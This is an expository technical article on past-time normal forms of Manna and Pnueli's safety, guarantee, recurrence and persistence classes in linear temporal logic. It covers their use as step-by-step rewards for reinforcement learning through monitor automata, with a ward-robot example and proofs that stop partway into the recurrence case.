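# Past-time normal forms of the safety–progress classes and their reading as rewards on monitor states

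## Infinite runs, past formulas and decision processes

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating requirements on processes that run forever. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about programs such as operating systems and plant controllers, which are meant to keep interacting with their surroundings rather than compute a result and stop. Typical requirements are that two processes never write to the same file at once, or that every request eventually gets an answer. In *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, Manna and Pnueli (1990) sorted such requirements into classes by how often something good has to happen: always, at least once, infinitely many times, or at every step from some point on.

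Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number called a reward at each step, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Someone may want such a program to satisfy a temporal requirement, which concerns the whole endless run, but each reward has to be given when only the past is available. Manna and Pnueli's classes help because whether a run satisfies a requirement in any of the four basic classes depends only on the steps at which some formula about the past holds.

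### Traces and future operators

A robot works on a hospital ward, and two basic facts may be true at each step. Fact r is that a request comes in, and fact a is that the robot gives an answer. A *letter* is the set of facts true at one step, so there are four letters: ∅, {r}, {a} and {r, a}. A *trace* is an infinite sequence of letters, with positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. A *prefix* is a non-empty finite beginning of a trace, and a *property* is a set of traces, namely those that meet some requirement. Manna and Pnueli treat a process that stops as an infinite one by repeating its last state forever.

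LTL adds operators about the future to the usual "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". At position t of a trace:

- X p (next) holds when p holds at t + 1.
- p U q (until) holds when q holds at some k ≥ t and p holds at every position from t up to, but not including, k.
- F p (eventually) holds when p holds at some k ≥ t.
- G p (always) holds when p holds at every k ≥ t.
- p W q (weak until) holds when p U q does, or when G p does; here q may never come.

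A trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at position 0. The robot's main requirement is G(r → F a), which means that whenever a request comes in, an answer comes at that step or later, because F includes the present.

### Past operators

The past operators mirror these. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024), in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, give the following truth conditions at position t:

- Y p (previous step) holds when t > 0 and p holds at t − 1.
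- p S q (since) holds when q holds at some k ≤ t and p holds at every position after k, up to and including t.
- O p (once so far) holds when p holds at some k ≤ t.
- H p (always so far) holds when p holds at every k ≤ t.

A *past formula* contains no temporal operators other than these. O p abbreviates "true S p", and H p abbreviates ¬O¬p.

Position 0 has no predecessor, so Y p is false there for every p, and ¬Y true holds only at position 0. For cases that need the opposite convention, Manna and Pnueli define a weak previous, written wY p here, as ¬Y¬p. It is true at position 0 for every p and agrees with Y p everywhere else. Their weak since, written p wS q here, is H p ∨ (p S q), so it also holds when p has held at every position so far, even if q never has. At position 0, p S q reduces to q, and p wS q reduces to p ∨ q.

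The difference matters for the robot at the start of the day. "No request is open" should mean that no request has come in since the last answer, and the weak formula (¬r) wS a expresses this correctly even when there has been no answer yet. On a trace that begins with ∅, nobody is waiting and the weak formula is true, but the strong formula (¬r) S a is false because it requires an earlier answer.

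Past operators add convenience but no expressive power, at least for formulas evaluated at position 0. Laroussinie and Schnoebelen (1995), in *A hierarchy of temporal logics with past*, credit this result to Dov Gabbay and illustrate it with "no problem without an earlier cause". For the robot, the analogue is that no answer comes before the first request, G(a → O r). The equivalent formula with only future operators, ¬(¬r U (a ∧ ¬r)), is harder to read. Laroussinie and Schnoebelen first print a shorter translation, the analogue of ¬(¬r U a), and correct it in a footnote because it wrongly rejects a trace whose first request and first answer fall in the same step. The restriction to position 0 is essential. "Y true" is equivalent to "false" at the start of every trace but at no later position, so one cannot swap the two inside a larger formula.

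Here are three past formulas on a six-step prefix. The first requires that if the robot answers now, a request occurred at this step or earlier. The second requires that no request is open, and the third that the robot has never answered at two consecutive steps.

| Position | Letter | a → O r | (¬r) wS a | H ¬(a ∧ Y a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {a} | false | true | true |
| 1 | {r} | true | false | true |
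| 2 | ∅ | true | false | true |
| 3 | {a} | true | true | true |
| 4 | {r, a} | true | true | false |
| 5 | ∅ | true | true | false |

At position 0 the robot answers without a request, so the first formula is false. It is true again at position 1, where the robot gives no answer. The second formula becomes false when the request arrives and true again when the robot answers. At position 4 a request and its answer occur together, so no request is left open. The third formula becomes false at position 4 and stays false, because H covers every earlier position.

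Filling in such a table takes very little memory. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, use the equivalence

p S q ≡ q ∨ (p ∧ Y(p S q)),

and the weak operators obey the same equation with wS for S and wY for Y. Each row therefore follows from the current letter and the truth values of the subformulas one row up. This is why a finite automaton, the monitor, can evaluate a past formula as the trace unfolds. It also hints at what past formulas cannot express. Thiébaux and colleagues give the example of a sequence of even length in which p holds throughout: an automaton with a handful of states recognises it, but no past formula does.

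### What a prefix decides

The truth conditions for Y and S refer only to position t and earlier positions, so by induction on the formula, the truth of a past formula at t depends only on the prefix of letters from 0 to t. Manna and Pnueli say that a finite sequence of length n *end-satisfies* a past formula p when p holds at position n − 1 of some infinite continuation, and the choice of continuation makes no difference. The six-step prefix above end-satisfies the first two formulas but not the third.

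For a future formula, by contrast, we ask whether all continuations of a prefix satisfy it, all violate it, or neither. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, treat these as the verdicts true, false and undecided. The first answer a makes F a true and G ¬a false. No prefix decides G(r → F a), because any prefix can be continued with {a} forever, which answers every request and satisfies the formula, or with {r} forever, which leaves requests unanswered and violates it. Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues (2025), in *Time for Timed Monitorability*, reach the same conclusion for "every request is eventually granted" and call monitoring it futile.

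No prefix can decide the request–answer requirement, but each prefix still carries useful information about it. "Is a request open now?" has a definite answer at every step, though that answer can change, as the second column of truth values in the table shows. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) prove that a true or false verdict, by contrast, is permanent under all further observations. Manna and Pnueli show that G(r → F a) is equivalent to (¬r) wS a holding infinitely often, so a run meets the requirement exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes end-satisfy that past formula.

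### Decision processes and satisfaction probability

So far the trace has simply been there. In reinforcement learning it comes from a robot acting in an uncertain environment, and the usual model is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. In the form that De Giacomo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives*, use, an MDP has a finite set of states, a set of actions, an initial state, a probability P(s, a, s′) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a labelling L that gives each state its letter. (The a in P stands for any action, not for the robot's answer.) "Markov" refers to P: the next state depends at random on the current state and action, and on nothing earlier. A run s₀, s₁, s₂, … produces the trace L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), …

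A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. In general it maps each finite history to a probability distribution over actions; a *stationary* policy depends on the current state alone. Once the policy is fixed, chance is all that remains, and there is exactly one probability measure on infinite runs that agrees with the step-by-step probabilities, a standard fact found for instance in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026). The *satisfaction probability* of a requirement φ under a policy π is the measure of the runs whose traces satisfy φ. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for learners with temporal tasks, has it as an expectation:

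Pr(π ⊨ φ) = E[1 if the trace satisfies φ, 0 otherwise].

The best possible value is the supremum over all policies, including those that depend on history.

For example, suppose the ward robot's state records only what happened at the current step, so there are four states, one per letter. The robot starts in the state with letter ∅ and has two actions, "try" and "wait". A try produces an answer at the next step with probability 0.8, and a wait never does. A new request arrives at each step with probability 0.1, and all these events are independent. If the robot always tries, the chance that a request is still open after three further steps is 0.2³ = 0.008, and this chance tends to zero as the number of steps grows. Hence G(r → F a) has satisfaction probability 1, because the runs in which every try fails together have probability 0.

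Another requirement is that every request be answered at the next step, written G(r → X a) or, in past form, G(Y r → a). The policy meets this for all of the first ten requests with probability 0.8¹⁰, about 0.11. Because requests keep coming, it satisfies the formula with probability 0, although it satisfies the earlier requirement with probability 1.

### Rewards that depend on history

The expectation above is, in a sense, an expected reward, with a single reward of 1 for a trace that satisfies φ. But that reward is given only when an infinite run is over. Standard reinforcement learning uses a reward R(s) at each step and usually maximises the expected discounted sum R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Ideally, the robot would also be rewarded step by step, for example with 1 whenever no request is open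 and 0 otherwise.

Compare a run that begins {r}, ∅, which is possible in a ward where the day may open with a request, with one that begins ∅, ∅. After two letters, both runs are in the state with letter ∅. The robot should get reward 0 in the first run, where a request is open, and 1 in the second, where none is. No reward that depends only on the state can take both values. Nor can a policy that depends only on the state make the robot try exactly while a request is open, because in state ∅ it must sometimes try and sometimes wait.

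A reward of this kind, which depends on the history of states, is called *non-Markovian*. Common learning methods keep one estimate of future reward for each state, or for each state and action, and update it from the reward just received and the estimate at the next state. This is sound only if what follows a state does not depend on how the run reached it. Otherwise one estimate has to cover several different situations, mixed in proportions that change with the policy. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) states that classical methods do not apply directly to such rewards, and that tasks in temporal logic naturally lead to them.

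In a very small example from Thiébaux and colleagues, an agent in a start state has two actions, which reach a goal state with probability 0.1 and 0.5 respectively and otherwise leave the agent where it is. In the goal state the agent can stay or go back to the start. It earns a reward of 1 only the first time it reaches the goal, so the rewarding condition is the past formula g ∧ ¬Y O g, "goal now and never before". With γ = 0.9 the better action is worth 0.45/0.55, about 0.82, and what the agent does after reaching the goal doesn't change this value.

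If someone replaces this with a reward of 1 for being in the goal state, staying there forever is worth about 8.2 and going back each time is worth about 3.1. The new reward creates a strong preference for staying that was not part of the task.

In this example, adding one bit to the state to record whether the goal has already occurred makes the reward depend only on the current state again. Thiébaux and colleagues trace the general method to Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), who attached rewards to past formulas and extended the state with enough history to evaluate them. Combining the environment with a monitor serves the same purpose.

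This makes the truth value of a past formula available as a reward at every step, but leaves open what a learner should do with the resulting infinite sequence of ones and zeros. Adding them with discounting is usual in the field, and it caused no problem for the once-only reward above. But in Manna and Pnueli's classes, a requirement is that a past formula holds on all prefixes ("always"), some prefix ("eventually"), infinitely many ("infinitely often") or all but finitely many ("eventually always"), and none of these conditions is obviously a sum.

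## The four normal forms and how common requirements are written in them

A trace has infinitely many prefixes, and a set of finite sequences can pick out traces by how many of those prefixes it contains. Manna and Pnueli define four operators for this. If Φ is a set of non-empty finite sequences, then

- A(Φ) is the set of traces with all their prefixes in Φ,
- E(Φ) is the set of traces with at least one prefix in Φ,
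- R(Φ) is the set of traces with infinitely many prefixes in Φ,
- P(Φ) is the set of traces with all but finitely many prefixes in Φ.

R stands for "recurrently" and P for "persistently". A property is a *safety* property if it equals A(Φ) for some Φ. It is a *guarantee* property if it equals some E(Φ), a *recurrence* property if it equals some R(Φ), and a *persistence* property if it equals some P(Φ).

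For the ward robot, let Φ contain the finite sequences that end with no request open, which are those that end-satisfy (¬r) wS a. The operators turn this one set into requirements of very different strength:

| Set of traces | Formula | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A(Φ) | G((¬r) wS a) | Every request gets an answer in the step in which it comes in. |
| E(Φ) | F((¬r) wS a) | If a request comes in at step 0, an answer comes then or later. |
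| R(Φ) | GF((¬r) wS a) | Every request gets an answer then or later. |
| P(Φ) | FG((¬r) wS a) | From some step on, no request is ever open. |

E(Φ) asks for very little, because a trace whose first letter is anything but {r} already has a one-letter prefix in Φ.

The definitions require a property to equal A(Φ), not just be contained in it. *Relating Hierarchy of Linear Temporal Properties to Model Checking* (Černá and Pelánek, 2003) states the safety condition with "for every w ∈ P" where it needs "if and only if". Taken literally, that would make every property a safety property, since Φ could be the set of all finite sequences. *Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (Esparza, Rubio and Sickert, 2023) follows the same formulation but uses "if and only if".

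### From formulas to classes

The central theorem concerns properties that some temporal formula expresses. Such a property is

- a safety property if and only if G p expresses it for some past formula p,
- a guarantee property if and only if F p does,
- a recurrence property if and only if GF p does,
- a persistence property if and only if FG p does.

Let esat(p) be the set of finite sequences that end-satisfy p. Unfolding the definitions shows that the four normal forms G p, F p, GF p and FG p denote A(esat(p)), E(esat(p)), R(esat(p)) and P(esat(p)) respectively, so each form stays inside its class.

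Take any trace. Each of its prefixes ends at exactly one position t, and each position ends exactly one prefix. Because p is a past formula, p holds at t exactly when the prefix ending at t belongs to esat(p). So statements about positions at which p holds translate word for word into statements about prefixes in esat(p):

- G p holds when p holds at every position, that is, when all prefixes are in esat(p).
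- F p holds when p holds at some position, that is, when some prefix is in esat(p).
- GF p holds when for every t there is a k ≥ t at which p holds. A finite set of positions would have a last member, so this means that p holds at infinitely many positions.
- FG p holds when there is a t such that p holds at every k ≥ t. The positions at which p fails then all lie before t, so there are only finitely many of them. Conversely, if p fails at only finitely many positions, any t after the last of them will do.

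The converse, that every expressible property in a class has the matching normal form, is harder because Φ may be a set that no past formula describes. For instance, if Φ is the set of even-length sequences, R(Φ) is the set of all traces, which GF true expresses even though "true" does not describe Φ. Manna and Pnueli state the converse for all the classes and refer to Lenore Zuck's 1986 thesis for the proof. *A first-order logic characterization of safety and co-safety languages* (Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues, 2022) lists the cases G p and F p as known results ("co-safety" is another name for guarantee).

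### Negation

Negation exchanges safety with guarantee and recurrence with persistence. Let Φ′ be the set of non-empty finite sequences outside Φ. A trace is outside A(Φ) exactly when at least one of its prefixes is in Φ′, so the complement of A(Φ) is E(Φ′). A trace is outside R(Φ) exactly when only finitely many of its prefixes are in Φ, which means that all but finitely many are in Φ′. The complement of R(Φ) is therefore P(Φ′). In formulas,

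¬G p ≡ F ¬p and ¬GF p ≡ FG ¬p,

and ¬p is again a past formula.

This is useful when failure is easier to describe than success. The robot fails its main requirement when some request stays open forever. "A request is open" is the past formula (¬a) S (r ∧ ¬a), the negation of (¬r) wS a, so failure is FG((¬a) S (r ∧ ¬a)).

Manna and Pnueli give another example, a standard condition on schedulers called weak fairness. It requires that no program reach a point after which it is always ready to run but never runs. If e means that the program is ready and k that it is running, the condition is ¬FG(e ∧ ¬k). By duality, this is equivalent to GF(¬e ∨ k), which means that the program is infinitely often either not ready or running.

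### Rewriting common requirements

People usually state a requirement by looking ahead from the event that triggers it, as in "when a request comes in, an answer must follow". To find the past form, one chooses a later position where one can check the requirement and describes what must have happened by then. In the table, p and q are past formulas, which in the simplest case are single facts.

| Requirement | Formula looking ahead | Normal form |
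|---|---|---|
| p holds until q does, or forever if q never comes | p W q | G(p ∨ O q) |
| p holds until q does, and q does come | p U q | F(q ∧ wY H p) |
| If p ever occurs, q holds from then on | G(p → G q) | G(O p → q) |
| If p ever occurs, q eventually holds for good | G(p → FG q) | FG(O p → q) |
| Every request gets an answer | G(r → F a) | GF((¬r) wS a) |
| Every request gets an answer within three steps | G(r → a ∨ X a ∨ XX a ∨ XXX a) | G(YYY r → a ∨ Y a ∨ YY a ∨ YYY a) |

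**Weak until**, which requires p to hold until the first q, or forever if q never comes, is written G(p ∨ O q). Before the first q, O q is false, so p must hold at each position. From the first q on, O q is true and the formula requires nothing more. With ¬a for p and r for q, this becomes G(a → O r), the earlier requirement that no answer comes before the first request.

The until formula p U q requires q at some position and p at all positions before it. Its past-time form is F(q ∧ wY H p), where wY is the weak previous operator, which is always true at position 0. If a trace begins with {q}, p U q holds at once, regardless of p. But Y H p is false at position 0, so F(q ∧ Y H p) would reject this trace if q never held again. Aminof and colleagues use a similar formula for planning, F(g ∧ H s), which requires reaching a goal g with the safety condition s true throughout, including at the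 goal.

**From then on.** G(p → G q) means that for every position i where p holds and every j ≥ i, q holds at j. Quantifying over j first gives the equivalent formula G(O p → q), which means that for every j, if p holds at some i ≤ j, then q holds at j.

**Eventual stability.** G(p → FG q) is equivalent to FG(O p → q). If p never occurs, both formulas hold. If p occurs, O p is true from the first occurrence on, and both formulas reduce to FG q, which has the same truth value at every position because no finite prefix affects it.

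**Response.** Every request r gets an answer a exactly when (¬r) wS a, which means that no request is open, holds infinitely often. Suppose every request gets an answer. If there are infinitely many answers, no request is open at any of those steps. If there are only finitely many, no request can come in after the last one, so none is open from then on. Either way, (¬r) wS a holds infinitely often. Conversely, if a request comes in at position i and no answer comes at i or later, a request is open at every position from i on, so (¬r) wS a holds only finitely often.

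If the strong S replaced wS, the formula would be false on the trace ∅, ∅, ∅, …, which meets the requirement because it contains no requests. The simpler formula GF a ("infinitely many answers") is also false on this trace.

With a three-step deadline, a request at position i must be answered by position i + 3. The normal form checks the request at i + 3, and YYY r is false at positions 0, 1 and 2, where no deadline can have expired. Adding the deadline turns a recurrence property into a safety property. For the robot that always tries, this lowers the satisfaction probability from 1 to 0, as the one-step deadline did, even though a single request now misses its deadline with probability only 0.2⁴ = 0.0016.

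Here are the values of the past formulas on some short traces, with 1 for true and 0 for false. In the first five rows and the last row, the final letter shown repeats forever.

| Past formula | Trace | Values from position 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| p ∨ O q | {p}, {p}, {q}, ∅, ∅, … | 1 1 1 1 1 … | G true |
| p ∨ O q | {p}, ∅, {q}, ∅, ∅, … | 1 0 1 1 1 … | G false |
| q ∧ wY H p | {p}, {p}, {q}, ∅, ∅, … | 0 0 1 0 0 … | F true |
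| q ∧ wY H p | {p}, ∅, {q}, ∅, ∅, … | 0 0 0 0 0 … | F false |
| O p → q | {p}, ∅, {q}, {q}, {q}, … | 0 0 1 1 1 … | G false, FG true |
| (¬r) wS a | {r}, ∅, {a}, {r}, ∅, {a}, … | 0 0 1 0 0 1 … | GF true, FG false |
| YYY r → a ∨ Y a ∨ YY a ∨ YYY a | {r}, ∅, ∅, ∅, {a}, ∅, ∅, … | 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 … | G false |

In the last row the answer comes one step late. The past formula is true again at position 4, but G has already failed.

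Requirements that depend on how the run started can also be written in these forms. The formula *first*, defined as ¬Y true, holds only at position 0. "If p holds at the start, q always holds" is G(O(*first* ∧ p) → q), and "if p holds at the start, q holds at some point" is F(O(*first* ∧ p) → q). Manna and Pnueli use these formulas for programs that are meant to stop. If p means that the input is valid, the G formula can express partial correctness, which requires that a program given valid input never stops with a wrong result. The F formula can express total correctness, which requires that a program given valid input stops with the right result.

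Requirements in ordinary language are often ambiguous between these classes. "The system responds to p with q" could mean a single response to a p at the start (guarantee), a response to every p (recurrence), or permanent q after any p (persistence). Manna and Pnueli also list GF p → GF q, under which the system may ignore any finite number of occurrences of p. This formula needs two past formulas and falls outside all four classes.

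### When the outer operators mislead

FG(F a) is equivalent to GF a, although it begins with FG like a persistence property, as Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues (2026) point out in *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques*. F a holds at a position when an answer comes then or later. If F a holds from some position on, another answer always follows, so there are infinitely many. Conversely, if there are infinitely many answers, F a holds at every position, so FG(F a) holds.

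No choice of Φ makes GF a a persistence property. Suppose GF a were equal to P(Φ). If any finite sequence u is continued with ∅ forever, the resulting trace has only finitely many answers, so it is outside P(Φ), and infinitely many of its prefixes are outside Φ. One of these prefixes consists of u followed by at least one ∅. We can append {a} to that prefix and use the result as the new u. Repeating this forever gives a trace with infinitely many answers and infinitely many prefixes outside Φ. This trace satisfies GF a but isn't in P(Φ), which contradicts the assumption.

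The proof that FG p denotes a persistence property fails when p is F a, because the prefix ending at t does not always settle whether F a holds at t. The same problem arises with GF(G a), which looks like a recurrence formula but is equivalent to the persistence formula FG a, and with G(F a), which looks like a safety formula but denotes a recurrence property. The outer operators determine the class only when the formula inside them is a past formula.

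A different mistake is to evaluate a forward-looking formula on each prefix from its first letter. Weinhuber and colleagues give an example that can be adapted to the ward. Let m mean that the robot is moving, and let σ be r ∧ X(m U a), which means that a request comes in and, from the next step, the robot moves until it answers. On the trace {r}, {m}, {a}, ∅, ∅, …, σ holds only at position 0, so GF σ is false. Yet infinitely many prefixes satisfy σ from their first letter, because every prefix of three or more letters contains the completed pattern.

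A past formula avoids this by describing the moment at which the pattern ends. A natural attempt is a ∧ Y(m S r), "answer now, and up to the previous step nothing but moving since a request". This is still wrong. On {r}, {m, a}, {m, a}, … it is true at every position after the first, though the only request came at position 0. The remedy, in past form, is to count only the first answer after each request:

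GF σ ≡ GF(a ∧ Y((m ∧ ¬a) S r)).

Now each position where σ holds leads to exactly one end position, the position of the next answer. There are therefore infinitely many end positions exactly when σ holds at infinitely many positions.

### The class belongs to the set of traces

A formula can also express a simpler property than its syntax suggests. Černá and Pelánek give the example G p ∨ (p U q), whose until seems to require that q eventually happen. The formula is equivalent to p W q, so it is a safety property with normal form G(p ∨ O q). *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, a page in the manual of the temporal logic library Spot, includes p W F(p → q) among its randomly generated formulas. If p always holds, the weak until is satisfied. If p fails somewhere, p → q is true there, so F(p → q) is true at position 0 and the weak until is again satisfied. The formula therefore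 holds on every trace, and its normal form is G true.

One therefore has to look at the traces to classify a property. Cimatti and colleagues define a safety property as one for which every violating trace has a prefix that cannot be continued to satisfy the property. By this definition, p U q is not a safety property. The trace {p}, {p}, {p}, … violates p U q because q never holds, but every prefix of it can be continued with a step where q holds, which satisfies p U q.

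The classes also overlap. H p can change only from true to false, so it holds infinitely often exactly when it always holds, and likewise for "from some point on". Similarly, O p can change only from false to true. Manna and Pnueli use this to show that every safety or guarantee property is also both a recurrence and a persistence property:

G p ≡ GF H p ≡ FG H p and F p ≡ GF O p ≡ FG O p.

So "the" class of a property usually means the smallest one that contains it.

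The older division into safety and liveness is much coarser. Leslie Lamport introduced it informally in 1977, describing a safety property as one that rules out something bad and a liveness property as one that guarantees something good. Alpern and Schneider gave a precise definition of liveness in 1985: every finite sequence can be extended to satisfy the property. This puts F a, GF a and FG a in one class, although they require one answer, infinitely many answers and an eventually unbroken series of answers. Some properties, such as p U q, are neither safety nor liveness. No continuation of the prefix ∅ satisfies p U q, so it isn't a liveness property, but it is the conjunction of the safety property p W q and the liveness property F q. Manna and Pnueli prove that every property splits in this way. For a property outside the safety class, the liveness part can come from the same class as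 the original, which is why they call the two classifications "orthogonal". *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) uses "liveness" more narrowly, for the form GF p alone.

Spot sorts 55 specification patterns that Dwyer and colleagues published in 1998 by the smallest class that contains each one. There are 37 safety properties, 12 recurrence properties, one guarantee property, one persistence property and two obligation properties, which combine safety and guarantee. The safety, guarantee and obligation classes all lie inside the recurrence class, so GF p with a suitable past formula p can express 52 of the 55 patterns. FG p can express one more, and the remaining two need several past formulas.

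## Why every property in a class has its normal form

The definitions of the four classes allow Φ to be any set of finite sequences, even one that no formula or computer program could describe. But if a property in one of these classes can be expressed in LTL, it has that class's normal form, no matter which Φ was used to show that it belongs to the class.

The proof is scattered over several works. Orna Lichtenstein, Amir Pnueli and Lenore Zuck introduced the classes in *The Glory of the Past* (1985). As Esparza and colleagues recount, that paper also states that every temporal formula is equivalent to a conjunction of formulas GF p ∨ FG q, where p and q are past formulas. It gives no proof and only remarks that the result rests on earlier work, including five other papers. Zuck gave the details in three chapters of her 1986 thesis, which Manna and Pnueli cite for the proof. For the forms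 G p and F p, Cimatti and colleagues also credit Wolfgang Thomas (1988).

In 1992 Edward Chang, Manna and Pnueli described the same classes using only future operators, again only sketching a proof. Cimatti and colleagues note that some authors still presented the safety case of this version as an open problem in 2021. *An Efficient Normalisation Procedure for Linear Temporal Logic* (2020) proves the future-only version directly, without automata.

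Manna and Pnueli did prove a matching theorem about automata. If we take the 1985 result as given, that theorem supplies nearly everything else.

### From a formula to an automaton

For any LTL formula, the 1985 result provides past formulas p₁, …, pₙ and q₁, …, qₙ such that the formula is equivalent to

(GF p₁ ∨ FG q₁) ∧ … ∧ (GF pₙ ∨ FG qₙ).

Zuck proved this by turning the formula into an automaton, breaking the automaton into simple components, and translating those into regular expressions, then back into a formula. Esparza and colleagues mention later proofs by Reynolds and by Guelev that avoid automata. These start from Gabbay's theorem that every formula mixing past and future operators is equivalent to a Boolean combination of formulas that each use only one kind.

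The conjunction doesn't yet reveal the class of a property. For the ward robot, "every request gets an answer" can come out as

GF a ∨ FG((¬r) wS a),

which means that there are infinitely many answers or, from some step on, no request is open. This is correct, but it contains an FG, although the property is a recurrence property and GF((¬r) wS a) expresses it alone. We need a way to remove the FG part whenever the property allows it.

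Manna and Pnueli do this with a deterministic automaton, which has finitely many states, a start state, and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next letter. Each state is a row of truth values, one for every subformula of the pᵢ and qᵢ. The current letter and the previous row determine each new row, as in the robot's table of past formulas. Let Vᵢ be the set of states where pᵢ is true, and Kᵢ the set where qᵢ is true. The automaton *accepts* a trace if, for every i, its run visits Vᵢ infinitely often or stays in Kᵢ from some point on. By construction, it accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula.

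Only the truth values of a and (¬r) wS a matter for the robot, and they give three possible states: *answer* (the robot answers now), *clear* (no answer now and no request open) and *open* (a request is open). The automaton starts in *clear* and moves as follows.

| Current state | Next on ∅ | Next on {r} | Next on {a} or {r, a} |
|---|---|---|---|
| *answer* | *clear* | *open* | *answer* |
| *clear* | *clear* | *open* | *answer* |
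| *open* | *open* | *open* | *answer* |

There is one pair of sets, V = {*answer*} and K = {*answer*, *clear*}.

A past formula can express "the automaton is now in state s". It is the conjunction of the subformulas that are true in row s and the negations of those that are false there. Dropping redundant conjuncts leaves ¬((¬r) wS a) for *open* and ¬a ∧ ((¬r) wS a) for *clear*. The formula for a set of states is the disjunction of its members' formulas.

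### Automata that cannot count

The states were easy to describe because they were made from past formulas. An automaton from another source, such as a translation program, may have states that no past formula describes. This depends on whether the automaton has a *counter*, which means that repeating some finite word u takes it through two or more different states and back to the first. An automaton with no counter is *counter-free*.

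The automata built from past formulas are all counter-free. A letter makes p S q true if q holds, makes it false if neither p nor q holds, and leaves it unchanged if only p holds, so no letter flips its value. If a word u is repeated, and p and q already go through the same values in every repetition, then the whole word also either sets p S q to true, sets it to false or leaves it unchanged. Its value therefore settles after one more repetition. Y p copies the value of p from one step earlier, so it settles one repetition after p does. The values of the basic facts repeat from the beginning, so every subformula built from them eventually settles. From then on, each repetition of u ends in the same row, so u cannot take the automaton around a loop of several states.

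Conversely, every state of a counter-free automaton has a past formula. One proof uses *reset automata*, in which each letter either leaves every state unchanged or sends all states to the same one. A reset automaton is in state s exactly when the last letter that reset it sent it to s, or when it started in s and no letter has reset it. If *enter* means that the current letter resets the automaton to s, and *stay* means that the letter does not move the automaton out of s, then the formula for "now in s" is *stay* S *enter*, or *stay* wS *enter* if s is the start state.

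In a *cascade* of reset automata, each automaton reads the input letter and the current states of the automata before it. Past formulas already describe those earlier states, so *enter* and *stay* can use these formulas with Y in front. *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (Boker, Lehtinen and Sickert, 2022) states that every counter-free automaton is "homomorphic" to such a cascade, meaning that each of its states corresponds to a set of combined states of the cascade. The result goes back to Krohn and Rhodes in the 1960s. *On the Cascaded Decomposition of Automata* (Maler and Pnueli) gives a constructive proof in terms of automata and applies it to past formulas.

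Gastin, in *Cascade Decomposition of Asynchronous Zielonka Automata*, has a small example that is not itself a reset automaton. A lamp has three levels, low, medium and high, and at each step someone presses a button u, which makes it one level brighter if possible, or d, which makes it one level dimmer. Pressing u sends low to medium and medium to high, so it is neither a reset nor without effect. But the automaton has no counter, since repeated presses of either button end at high or low. If the lamp starts at high, it is now low exactly when

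d ∧ Y(d ∨ ((u → Y d) S (d ∧ Y d))).

Two presses of d in a row always lead to low. The lamp is low again whenever u and d have alternated since then and d came last. On the presses d, d, u, d, u, u, d, the formula is true after the second and fourth presses, which is when the lamp is low.

*Classifying Discrete Temporal Properties* (Wilke, 1999) replaces cascades with an induction on the number of states and letters. If every letter permutes the states, then each letter leaves every state fixed, because there is no counter, and there is nothing to describe. Otherwise some letter b sends the states into a smaller set. When the word is cut at each b, the pieces in between use one letter fewer, and the sequence of pieces acts on fewer states. The induction therefore gives formulas for both, which can be combined. These are future formulas, evaluated at the first letter of a finite sequence.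 Reversing every sequence turns them into past formulas, and this is harmless because a set of sequences has a counter-free automaton exactly when the set of reversed sequences has one.

By Zuck's result, a property is expressible in LTL if and only if some counter-free automaton specifies it. Manna and Pnueli summarise this by writing that an automaton specifies an LTL property if and only if it is counter-free, which is too strong if taken literally. For example, an automaton that switches between two states at every letter and accepts every trace has a counter, but GF true expresses its property.

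### Safety and guarantee

Suppose that an LTL formula expresses Π and that Π = A(Φ) for some Φ. Let Pref(Π) be the set of all finite prefixes of traces in Π. Manna and Pnueli show that Π = A(Pref(Π)). Every trace in Π has all its prefixes in Pref(Π), so Π ⊆ A(Pref(Π)). Conversely, every prefix of a trace in Π is in Φ, so Pref(Π) ⊆ Φ. A trace with all its prefixes in Pref(Π) therefore has them all in Φ, and so belongs to Π.

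We still need a past formula for Pref(Π). Call a state of the automaton for Π *hopeful* if the automaton accepts some trace when started there. Acceptance depends only on a run's long-term behavior, so two prefixes that lead to the same state have the same good continuations. A prefix is therefore in Pref(Π) if and only if it leads to a hopeful state. Let p be the past formula for "the automaton is now in a hopeful state". Then esat(p) = Pref(Π), and G p expresses Π.

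Every prefix can be extended to a trace that satisfies the robot's requirement, so all three states are hopeful and A(Pref(Π)) is the set of all traces. Some of these traces violate the requirement, so it is not a safety property.

The guarantee case follows from the safety case. The complement of a guarantee property is a safety property, and the negation of the property's LTL formula expresses it. Some formula G p therefore expresses the complement, and F ¬p expresses the guarantee property. Here p means that some continuation of the trace violates the guarantee property, and ¬p means that every continuation satisfies it.

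### Recurrence and persistence

Now suppose that Π = R(Φ). Every finite sequence may have an extension in Π, as it does for the robot, so checking which prefixes can be extended no longer helps. Manna and Pnueli instead look at the states that a run visits infinitely often, building on Lawrence Landweber's 1969 work.

We can assume that every state is reachable. A set C of states is a *cycle* if some path starts at a state in C, visits all of C and nothing else, and returns to where it started. The states that a run visits infinitely often form a cycle, and this cycle alone determines whether the automaton accepts. A cycle is *good* if it leads to acceptance. The main step is to show that **for a recurrence property, any cycle that contains a good cycle is also good**.

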